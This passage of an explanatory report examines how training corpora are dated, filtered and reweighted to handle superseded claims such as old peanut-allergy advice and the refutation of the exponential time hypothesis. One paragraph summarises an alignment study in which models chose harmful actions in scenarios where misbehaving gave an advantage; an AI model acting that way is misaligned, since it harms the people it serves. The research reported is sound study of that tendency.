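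| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |
| date_guesser | 544 | 110 | 346 |

So the best program was wrong on about one page in eleven. The test counts a date that is off by one day as an error, so a developer who needs only the year would see fewer mistakes. But it covers only pages with a clearly identifiable date, so it doesn't show how many web pages have none. Most of the pages are in German, and the comparison comes from the project that makes the winning program.

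Even when a page's date is correct, some of its content may be from another time. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo using 393 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The researchers searched for pages from before each question opened, then had a language model check about 73,000 results for later information. The model found some on 33.2% of Google's pages and 34.5% of DuckDuckGo's.

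Pages with old dates contained later information for several reasons. A missile database first published in 2017 had updates through 2023. A 2016 article was unchanged, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Older pages have had more time to pick up such additions, and the share with later information was about 46% for questions from 2021 but 27% for those from 2025. A developer who deleted everything with an old date would therefore lose some current information too.

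Forums are even harder to date, since one thread can contain posts written years apart. *Harvest* (2021) reports that in tests of software for extracting forum posts, the date of each post was the hardest item to recover.

When a page has no usable date, software can estimate one from its wording or from traces elsewhere on the web. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how computers answer questions about time, describes early methods that compared a document's vocabulary with word frequencies in different periods. It also describes Carbon Date, which looks for traces such as the first tweet that linked to a page or the first copy in a web archive. To date old books, *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) combines facts about the author, a library catalogue and a language model's estimate. But vocabulary can only date the prose, so if a 2025 article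 repeats the peanut advice of 2000 in modern language, these methods should date it to 2025. That date is correct for the article but doesn't show that the advice is obsolete.

### What crawl dates can guarantee

Authorship dates are hard to recover, so researchers often use crawl dates instead, which record when a crawler downloaded a page. *DHPLT* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova, 2026) uses them to build collections of text in 41 languages for studying how words change meaning. It treats the crawl date as the latest date a page could have been written, but a page downloaded in 2024 may date from 2001.

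The authorship date *a* of a downloaded text can be no later than its crawl date *c*. If a developer keeps only documents with *c* ≤ *T*, the corpus therefore contains nothing written after *T*. But if the developer keeps only documents with *c* > *T*, *a* has no lower limit, and the corpus may contain text of any age.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, wanted to test financial forecasts on past events without using a model already trained on text about the outcome. They sorted FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, by crawl year and trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

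To check the cutoffs, the team measured each model's perplexity on company news from different quarters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high when the model gives a text low probability. The 2020 model's perplexity began to rise steadily around its cutoff, and the other models' did the same around theirs. The filter had evidently kept out later news, but it did not remove old claims, so even the 2024 model could have learned from an article that tells parents to wait until age three.

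Crawl dates overstate the newness of some kinds of pages more than others. In *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles, most articles were crawled in the month they were published. Health advice may stay online unchanged and be crawled long after it was written. Even in a collection that mixes different kinds of pages, crawl dates give some indication of when the text was written. In the English part of Fedorova and colleagues' collection, the words most closely associated with "AI" came from video games in 2011–2015 and from chatbots and machine learning in 2020–2021. By 2024 they included ChatGPT.

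### Old copies in new crawls

Adding recent crawls to a corpus also adds old text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 30 to 40% of the addresses in recent crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had been crawled before, and their pages may or may not have changed since. Even a new address may hold old text if a site has moved or somebody has copied an article.

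In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on an earlier generation of models. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated each model's average perplexity for every month. They defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month with the lowest perplexity, meaning the month whose text the model predicted best.

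Three models trained on a corpus called the Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the corpus's official copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's developers included a copy from March 2023, but their model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, mostly from web crawls. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other websites had republished its articles, and the model's effective cutoff was around January 2020.

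Deduplication should have removed many of these copies, but it missed some that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. Removing duplicates could also make a model less current. The Pile's developers had deliberately repeated the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. A version of Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies from the web crawls made up a larger share of its training data.

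This is frequency matching applied to versions of a document, and larger models showed it too. Pythia models from under 1 billion to 12 billion parameters had the same effective cutoff as one another, and the same was true among LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion. The method shows which version of the wording a model predicts best, which isn't quite the same as which facts it will state. Still, it explains how a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 could know information from 2019 best.

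Deduplication can also skew a corpus's crawl dates toward recent years. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a corpus that, like Olmo 3's, keeps the most recently crawled copy of each page. Fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. The second version of the RedPajama corpus, described in *RedPajama* (2024), has the same bias because its developers processed the crawls from newest to oldest. A page that had been online since 2014 can therefore have a crawl date of 2023.

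Developers could avoid this loss with little effort by keeping the newest copy and recording the earliest crawl date of any identical copy, which gives a tighter upper limit on when the text was written. They would need more care with near-identical copies, since the few words that differ may be the correction.

### Why newer text is not always better supported

Even a perfect authorship date would be a poor guide to whether a claim is right. Researchers post preprints before review, and some later fail it. A paper in an online archive for computational complexity received a *Retraction Note* (2026) after an anonymous referee found a gap in the proof of a lemma on which every result in the paper depended. A corpus that included the paper but not the note would contain a recent, technical document whose results are unsupported.

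A newer claim can be wrong even when a journal has published it. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, respond to a newly published article that claimed to prove P ≠ NP, an open conjecture in computer science. They argue that the article falls far short of a proof because it makes an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms for SAT. The older view, that the question was still open, was better supported.

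Experimental findings can take much longer to be refuted. In the vitamin E case, a filter that favoured recent text would have promoted the supposed benefits for years before the HOPE trial contradicted them. It would have continued to do so to some extent afterwards, because many new articles still repeated the claim.

Publishers can make old advice look recent by changing the date on a page or by having a language model rewrite the text. If developers were known to favour recent dates, publishers who want models to repeat their content would have another reason to do this. A filter could compare successive crawls and ignore a new date on unchanged text, but paraphrases would be harder to catch.

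Dates are most useful when a later document expressly replaces an earlier one from the same body. The American Academy of Pediatrics' 2019 report on infant feeding outranks its 2008 report because it replaced that report, not just because it is newer. The CDC's 2025 page on vaccines and autism is one exception to this rule.

### When the correction is still rare

A correct new claim has the opposite problem, because hardly any documents contain it at first. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 is a recent example with unusually precise dates.

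The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the number of variables. Under a stronger version, the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), no algorithm can do much better than trying all 2^*n* combinations as the clauses get longer.

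OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of its algorithm, which apart from a much smaller factor is

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)).

Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves a constant times log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The exponent therefore eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*, so ETH is false, and so is SETH, which implies it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), posted a day later, presents another such algorithm, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

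By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. A month later Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These documents joined 27 years of papers, lecture notes and blog posts that treat the hypothesis as plausible.

Such an imbalance could last for years after a correction. Suppose that authors write about a subject at a steady rate, state the old claim for 27 years, and all switch to the new one on the day of the correction. The new claim would take another 27 years to appear as often as the old one, or about seven if the volume of writing grew by 10% a year throughout. The real delay could be longer, because authors don't all switch at once and recrawled copies of old pages add to the old total. Until the totals were equal, a model that matched frequencies would favour the old claim, except where the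 context pointed to the new one.

Other filters could lengthen the delay. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as primarily AI-generated, so a filter that removes machine-written text might remove one of the original sources of the correction. A rule that requires many independent sources would also have excluded it for the first few days. Some caution of this kind is still necessary to keep out papers like the one with the faulty lemma. In this case, the computer-checked proofs and the independent versions justified accepting the new claim within days. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, and two years passed between the LEAP trial and the American guidelines based on it.

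The refutation also shows why a curator can't simply delete everything that depends on a superseded claim. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH and similar assumptions, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. He mentioned a consequence for edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of text into another. If SETH is true, no algorithm can calculate edit distance in substantially less than time proportional to the square of the length.

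The conditional theorem that if SETH holds, edit distance requires roughly quadratic time is still correct, although SETH is now known to be false. The unconditional claim that edit distance requires roughly quadratic time may still be true, but SETH no longer supports it. Only the belief that SETH holds is superseded. A filter that searched for the hypothesis by name would treat all three statements alike.

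Practical advice may not need to change either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A textbook that warns programmers to expect slow performance on hard 3-SAT formulas is as useful as before.

Fortnow's 2016 post is still online. If a crawler visits it today, the crawl date will be later than the refutation, and in a corpus that records only crawl dates, the ten-year-old forecast will look current.

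### Experiments on the age of training data

Favouring recent text has drawbacks besides these errors. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested how much the age of a corpus matters. They trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters, each on a version of C4, a filtered web corpus, ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. They then trained each model further on five tasks with dated examples from news, Twitter and science, and tested it on examples from different years.

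Performance fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test, and by 2.84 points for each year between the further training data and the test. But further training on examples from the same period as the test didn't remove the effect of pretraining on data from a different period. In models with only 20 million parameters, the pretraining effect was just 0.08 points a year.

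Models did worse when the test data was either newer or older than the training corpus. The losses were steeper when the test data was newer, but the 2022 models also did worse than earlier ones on material from Barack Obama's presidency. Shifting a corpus towards recent text may therefore make a model worse at handling old documents. The experiment probably understates the effect of a text's true age, because Longpre and colleagues also divided their data by crawl date, so each corpus could contain text from any earlier year.

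General ability seems to depend little on the training data's cutoff year. The twelve models that Yan and colleagues trained had cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, but their average scores on seven standard tests ranged only from 39.4 to 41.8. Scores on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, rose by about six points over the period. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since most of the standard tests cover things that don't change from year to year.

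Neither set of experiments measured whether newer training data leads to fewer superseded answers. Yan and colleagues released all their models, so researchers could ask each one about medical guidelines that changed between 2013 and 2024 and see whether the answers change along with the guidelines. But the models may be too weak for this test. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they score about 25%, which is what guessing would give.

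## Removing and reweighting documents

Once a developer has a list of superseded claims, the simplest remedies are to delete some of the documents that make them or to change how often the model sees those documents. Both start with a program that scores every document, for example by the probability that it asserts a claim on the list. To filter, the developer drops every document that scores above a chosen threshold. To reweight, the developer turns each score into a weight and samples documents in proportion to their weights, so filtering is equivalent to using only weights of 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.5, the training run uses about half of the documents with that score, and at a weight of 3 it uses each of them three times. Multiplying a document's loss by its weight has a similar effect without the repetition.

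### The peanut advice in numbers

Suppose a corpus contains 900 pages with the old peanut advice and 100 with the new advice. (These counts are invented.) Let *k* be the share of old pages that the developer keeps, and *w* the weight of each new page. A model that matches frequencies would give the new advice a probability of

100*w* / (100*w* + 900*k*).

| Old pages kept | Weight of new pages | New against old | Probability of new advice |
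|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 100 to 900 | 10% |
| 900 | 9 | 900 to 900 | 50% |
| 900 | 81 | 8,100 to 900 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 | 100 to 90 | 53% |
| 9 | 1 | 100 to 9 | 92% |
| 90 | 4 | 400 to 90 | 82% |

The new advice starts at odds of 1 to 9, and removal and reweighting together multiply those odds by *w*/*k*. Removing the first 810 old pages improves the odds tenfold, and removing the next 81 does so again, so removing each of the last few pages has a large effect.

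A filter threshold chosen in the usual way, to maximize the F1 score, may leave too many outdated documents. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep medical knowledge out of a model, reports that this threshold would have left 15% of medical documents in its corpus. If a filter left 15% of the 900 old peanut pages, 135 would remain alongside 100 new ones. The new advice would then have a probability of 43%, and a program that always outputs the most likely answer would still give parents the old advice to wait.

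The formula is better for comparing options than for predicting what a model will say, because its assumptions often fail. It counts all pages equally, although one may mention the advice in passing and another may repeat it in every paragraph. It also ignores context, so a model could reach 82% overall and still give the old advice to parents who ask in the words of an old article. Finally, it treats one page shown 81 times as equivalent to 81 different pages, but a model can memorise a page's wording without learning to use the fact elsewhere. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a model trained largely on Russian and English web pages, reports that useful facts had become too rare in an enlarged corpus and that more passes through the data did not solve the problem.

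### Thresholds and graded weights

Developers have compared removing documents with reweighting them by general quality, but not by how current the documents are. *Olmo 3* tested keeping only the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of web text by quality score and repeating it 1.1 to 11.1 times to make up the volume. A graded scheme, in which better pages appeared more often, beat all four thresholds. Graded weights should also suit superseded claims, because many scores will be uncertain. If a classifier gives a page a 60% chance of asserting the old advice, the developer can keep it at a low weight instead of having to remove it or keep it at full weight.

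However, not every weighting scheme helps. *K2-V2* (2025), an open model, removed duplicates but then gave extra weight to documents that originally had many copies, as an indirect sign of quality. A document with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and one with more than a thousand got a weight of 10. A parenting article from 2001 that 200 sites had reprinted would get a weight of 8, while a new article on a single site would count once. This is worse for the new advice than plain deduplication, but far better than keeping all 200 copies.

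### The base-rate problem

Most documents in a general corpus assert no superseded claim, so even a good classifier can remove many good documents. Take a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, of which 1% assert a superseded claim. A classifier with 90% recall finds 9,000 of these 10,000 documents. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000, it removes 49,500 good documents. Its precision, the share of removed documents that assert a superseded claim, is 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%.

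In general, if π is the share of documents that assert a superseded claim, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate,

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

With the same recall, reaching 50% precision would require lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.9%, and reaching 90% precision would require lowering it to 0.1%. The problem is much worse for any single claim. If only 100 of the million documents gave the old peanut advice, a classifier with the 5% false-positive rate would remove 90 of them along with about 50,000 others.

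Wrongly removing 5% of good documents might do little harm to a very large corpus if the losses were random, but they are unlikely to be. The documents that most resemble old advice are those that discuss it, including corrections, so a low overall error rate can hide a very high one among them.

Developers can address the base-rate problem by narrowing the set of pages before running the classifier. Suppose a keyword search first collects the 1,000 peanut pages, of which 900 give the old advice. The same classifier then removes 810 old pages and five new ones, a precision of 99%, which leaves 95 new pages and 90 old ones. The developer has to repeat this for every claim on the list, but a keyword search takes little compute.

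A staged search also makes it practical to use a better classifier. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes using an 8-billion-parameter classifier to find factual pages. Running it on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 hours of processor time, so smaller models filtered the documents first and left it only about 5% to read. The whole sequence still found about 95% of the relevant pages with less than a tenth of the computation. This saving matters because judging whether a page asserts a claim or merely reports it probably needs a capable model.

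### Filtering out a whole subject

The strongest evidence that filtering works comes from attempts to keep models from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out biology that could help somebody make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

A language model first drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining corpus contained fewer than two of these keywords and was kept without further checks. Documents with two or more were flagged, and the strongest version of the filter removed them all. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and judged nearly half of them acceptable. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

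The filtered models scored no better than chance on one version of a test of this knowledge and showed no visible loss of general ability. They also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, far more than models made safe after pretraining could withstand. But when the answer was in the prompt, they used it. Removing every copy of the old peanut advice from a corpus would therefore not stop a model from repeating it from a retrieved page.

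Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training data while trying to preserve models' ability in biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. For the same reduction in medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less, because a document about something else may contain only a few medical sentences.

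The gap grew with model size. The largest model trained on token-filtered text predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing.

### Documents, passages and tokens

A filter for superseded claims can remove whole documents or single sentences, and the choice affects the text around the claim. Suppose an article says that paediatricians used to advise waiting until age three to give children peanuts, and then explains how the LEAP trial changed their minds. Dropping the article removes the correction along with the old advice. Deleting only the first sentence keeps the correction but may leave it referring to advice that the article no longer describes.

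Rathi and Radford tested two ways of handling unwanted tokens. One replaces them with a placeholder. The other, loss masking, leaves them in place for the model to read but doesn't train the model to predict them. With loss masking, the model could read the old peanut advice as context for the correction and learn to produce only the correction. Loss masking looks like the best fit for articles that contain both the old advice and the correction, though nobody seems to have tried it on superseded claims. It might also make the model worse at describing what doctors used to recommend.

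Labels for whole sentences or documents may be enough to train a filter that works on individual tokens. Rathi and Radford had a language model label sentences or documents as medical, and trained token classifiers on those labels. The resulting filters were only slightly less effective than filters based on labels for each token. A paediatrician could therefore mark sentences that give superseded advice and let the classifier find the exact words.

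Wrong labels are a bigger problem. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They found that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and a smaller share of everything else, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what is left. This works less well when the text worth keeping is 100 pages that closely resemble the 900 unwanted ones.

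### Why one side of a disagreement is harder to remove

Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, so a classifier can usually recognise it without assessing whether it is correct. Separating old peanut advice from new is harder because the two share almost all their words. The classifier has to detect differences in the age given ("three years" or "six months") and the infants covered (only those at high risk or others too), and whether the writer agrees with the advice or is only reporting it. *Position* (2026), a paper about how governments could misuse alignment methods for censorship, similarly distinguishes removing a specific fact or event, which keyword filters and website blocking can do, from removing a viewpoint, which requires a model that can interpret the text. Such models are increasingly easy to get, and a tool built with one to remove obsolete advice could also be used to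 remove dissent.

The goals also differ. O'Brien and colleagues could remove too much because they wanted a model with no knowledge of the subject. A curator of peanut advice needs the model to give the right answer about peanuts and infants, which it can't do if its training data contains nothing on the subject.

Models can also learn a fact from documents that never state it. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early checkpoints (saved copies) of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models and repeated a short stretch of pretraining on altered data. They chose facts that the model had learned in that stretch, such as the capital of a country, and replaced every document that mentioned both the country and the city. These made up 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that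 always gives the most common answer.

Learning stopped completely only when the team replaced every document that mentioned either the country or the city, which was 17 to 44% of the data. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training that the team did not alter. Even so, removing every page that states the old advice could leave the model with some tendency to give it, learned from pages about allergies, weaning or infant formula. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which examines how facts learned in English carry over to Persian, also found that removing the documents that mention both halves of a fact was not enough. Its main experiments instead remove every document about the subject. A curator can't do this with peanuts, because it would remove the new advice too.

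Nadkarni and colleagues also compared two ways of finding influential documents for multiple-choice questions that don't reduce to a pair of names. They replaced the documents ranked most relevant by either BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by shared words, or a neural search model. Replacing the documents that BM25 found reduced accuracy more in all six comparisons, by 13 to 42 points. A word-based search is therefore a reasonable first step in finding pages about a claim, though accuracy again stayed well above the baseline after the replacements.

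### Removing the old claim or adding the new one

Halving the old pages has the same effect in the formula as doubling the new ones. Experiments suggest that adding the wanted text often works better in practice than removing the old text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested both removing and adding documents as ways to change the behaviour of AI systems. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, followed by a smaller final phase, then asked what an AI assistant would do in situations where misbehaving might bring an advantage. The ordinary model chose the harmful action in 45% of cases. Filtering out text about AI, which replaced about 9% of the corpus, reduced this to 31%. Leaving that text in and adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems, equal to about 1% of the training data, reduced it to 9%. The team wrote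 the added documents to match the test questions, but results were similar on questions they had held back, at 40% for the ordinary model, 22% with filtering and 6% with the added documents.

That experiment measured tendencies, and facts may behave differently. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, and less well against tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Superseded claims fall between the two, because they are precise but a popular one may appear in thousands of documents.

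The evidence about facts is more direct for models that have already learned the wrong answer. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes training small models on false statements about capital cities, then training them further on text without those statements. In one set of runs with a Qwen model, the later text did not mention the affected countries, and the number of prompts that drew the false answer rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements suppressed the false answers. A developer who updates an existing model with newer text should therefore make sure that the text states the current advice, since leaving out the old advice may change nothing.

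### Losing corrections, histories and useful papers

Corrections such as the 2017 peanut guidelines restate the old claim, and classifiers often mistake this for an assertion. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this with misinformation, much of it about vaccines, and replies that refuted it. A fake-news classifier wrongly flagged 97.9% of the refutations, compared with 22.1% for GPT-3.5 and 10.2% for GPT-4. Prompts that explained the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it reduced such errors. Newer models would probably do better, but developers tend to use small classifiers on large corpora because they need less compute.

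Suppose that all 100 new pages in the peanut example mention the old advice to correct it, and that the classifiers make errors at the same rates as in that test. GPT-4, which missed 8.0% of the misinformation, would leave about 72 old pages and 90 new ones, raising the new advice's share from 10% to 55%. The fake-news classifier, which missed 5.1%, would leave about 46 old pages and only two new ones, lowering that share to about 4%. A developer who checked only how much old advice each classifier removed would choose the fake-news classifier, even though GPT-4 would leave a much larger share of new advice.

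Filtering can also remove histories, which a model needs to explain why advice changed. Many other documents are wrong in only one place. The American Academy of Pediatrics' 2000 statement is mainly about infant formulas, so dropping it because of its peanut advice would also remove the material on formulas. Dropping the French version of the EU directive because of one wrong number would leave the corpus without the French text of a law.

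Existing filters already make mistakes of this kind when they look for offensive text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to judge 500 sentences from web pages, and the annotators would have kept 88.5% of those that pretraining filters had flagged. The team chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure the filters' precision on a whole corpus. The errors were also uneven across groups. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a widely used list of sexual words flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender.

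Ordinary quality filters can remove much more text than filters for offensive content. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The filters for offensive text removed between 0.1% and 4.2% of mentions, depending on the filter and the group of people. A filter that kept pages resembling popular links from Reddit removed between 33% and 45%.

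Quality filters discard some useful text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a web search for pages that answered factual test questions, and confirms that training on such pages improved the model's scores. Of the most useful pages, 35% were in the final corpus, 41% had never been in the raw data, and 24% had been removed by a filter. The questions concerned facts that don't change, but a quality filter could just as easily discard a short correction notice. Before adding a filter against outdated claims, developers should check whether their existing filters are removing current information.

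### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have filtered or weighted a pretraining corpus by whether its scientific claims are current and then tested which claims the model prefers. Even methods for detecting disputed medical claims in open corpora remain under-explored, according to *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of medical text in those corpora. Companies may have run such experiments privately. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports for filters against harmful text, and many of the newer reports, including those on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any.

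In the closest experiment, from *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small models either on all the web text in FineWeb up to a given year or on only the last five years of it, then measured how well each model predicted text from the following year. The models trained on recent text usually did better on web pages and medical papers, but had no clear advantage on papers from arXiv, an archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Thomas and colleagues suggest sampling documents less often as they get older, rather than discarding old text.

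A model can get better at predicting next year's text without giving more correct answers, because it can improve by learning new names, topics and phrases. Some of next year's medical papers will also still repeat superseded claims, as the vitamin E literature did. In addition, FineWeb's dates show when pages were crawled rather than when they were written.

Researchers could run a better test with existing data. Vladika and colleagues confirmed that the open training data of the Olmo models contains Cochrane reviews, so the test could use their questions whose verdicts have changed. Following Nadkarni and colleagues' method, researchers could find the documents behind the old and new verdicts, drop or reweight them, and repeat part of the pretraining. They would need a second run with the same number of documents removed at random, to separate the effect of removing those particular documents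 from the effect of training on less text. They would also need to report how often the model gives either verdict, because a filter that removed the evidence for both would reduce outdated answers only by keeping the model from learning either one.

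## What filtering costs in data volume

Some quality filters already discard about 98% of web text. Before adding a filter for superseded claims, a developer should know how much more text it would remove and whether losing that text would make the model worse in general.

### Why models need so much text

Developers predict the effect of having more or less text with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In the best-known one, the Chinchilla law of 2022, a model's final loss is the sum of three terms, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains:

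L = E + A/*N*^α + B/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. *E* is the loss that remains however large the model and the corpus are. The second term shrinks as the model grows, because a small model can't represent all the patterns in language. The third term shrinks as the corpus grows, so even a very large model predicts text poorly if it was trained on too little text.

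Under this law, training uses a computing budget most efficiently at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. Developers often train on far more, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens.

Heavily filtered text can't easily supply a training run of 32 trillion tokens. For *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues filtered DCLM-Pool, 240 trillion tokens of text that Common Crawl collected before 2023, down to DCLM-Baseline, which holds about 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. A developer using only DCLM-Baseline would have to go through it more than eight times to reach 32 trillion. The web won't close this gap soon. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that web text grows roughly linearly while the computing power used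 to train AI grows exponentially, and it lists medical text as already scarce.

### How far repetition can replace new text

The standard reference on repeating training data is a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that repeating data for up to about four epochs did almost no harm compared with using new text. Further repetition still helped noticeably until about 16 epochs, and the gains ended at around 40.

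In the simplest formula of this kind, the *k*-th pass through *n* tokens is worth *n*δ^(*k*−1) new tokens, where δ is less than 1. Even endless repetition is then worth no more than *n*/(1 − δ) tokens. If δ were 0.8, a corpus could never be worth more than five times its size. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that repetition can be worse than this formula suggests, because too much of it made the loss rise instead of levelling off.

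Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on Common Crawl text for up to 16 epochs, and compared them with models trained on new text only. Suppose a run has *U* different tokens and sees *D* tokens in total, counting repeats. If one pass through *U*_eq new tokens would give the same loss, the average value of a repeated token is

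η = (*U*_eq − *U*) / (*D* − *U*).

An η of 1 means that repeated text is as useful as new text, and an η of 0 means that it is worthless. In a second epoch, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to 0.5 after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300 tokens per parameter.

The same results can be used to estimate how much training value filtering removes. If a filter removes half of a corpus, a second epoch restores the original number of training tokens. In a separate set of runs on one billion unique tokens, with models of 59 million to one billion parameters, tokens repeated in a second epoch were worth 0.93 to 1.01 times as much as new ones, so the filtered corpus would be worth 97 to 100% of the original. Removing three quarters would require four epochs. The repeated tokens were then worth 0.81 times as much as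 new ones in the smallest model and 0.59 times as much in the largest, so the filtered corpus would be worth 86% of the original for the smallest model and 69% for the largest. Removing 1% would cause practically no loss.

Repeating a fixed corpus harms larger models after fewer epochs. In Chai and Xiong's runs, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A small corpus also limits how large a model is worth training. With 500 million unique tokens, they predicted the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, and beyond that point extra computation raised the loss.

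All these models are small, and bigger corpora may tolerate more repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, and finds the same pattern in experiments with language models.

Chai and Xiong found that concentrating repeats on fewer documents raised the loss even when the total amount of repetition was the same. A developer who repeats a few pages dozens of times to outweigh an old claim is concentrating repeats in this way, although a few pages are too small a part of a corpus to affect the average loss much.

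### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make the strongest argument against filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They asked which version of a corpus gives the best model if the amount of compute doesn't matter. For each version, they varied model size and training length to find the lowest loss they could reach.

Researchers trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of DCLM-Pool ranging from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters.

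| Filter | Text it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three of these filters and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

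The main measure was the average loss on text from three other collections: C4, a set of educational web pages, and a set of texts written by a language model. Among models with 15 million parameters, the one trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained on the output of the first four filters, and showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training. Larger models reached that point sooner. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

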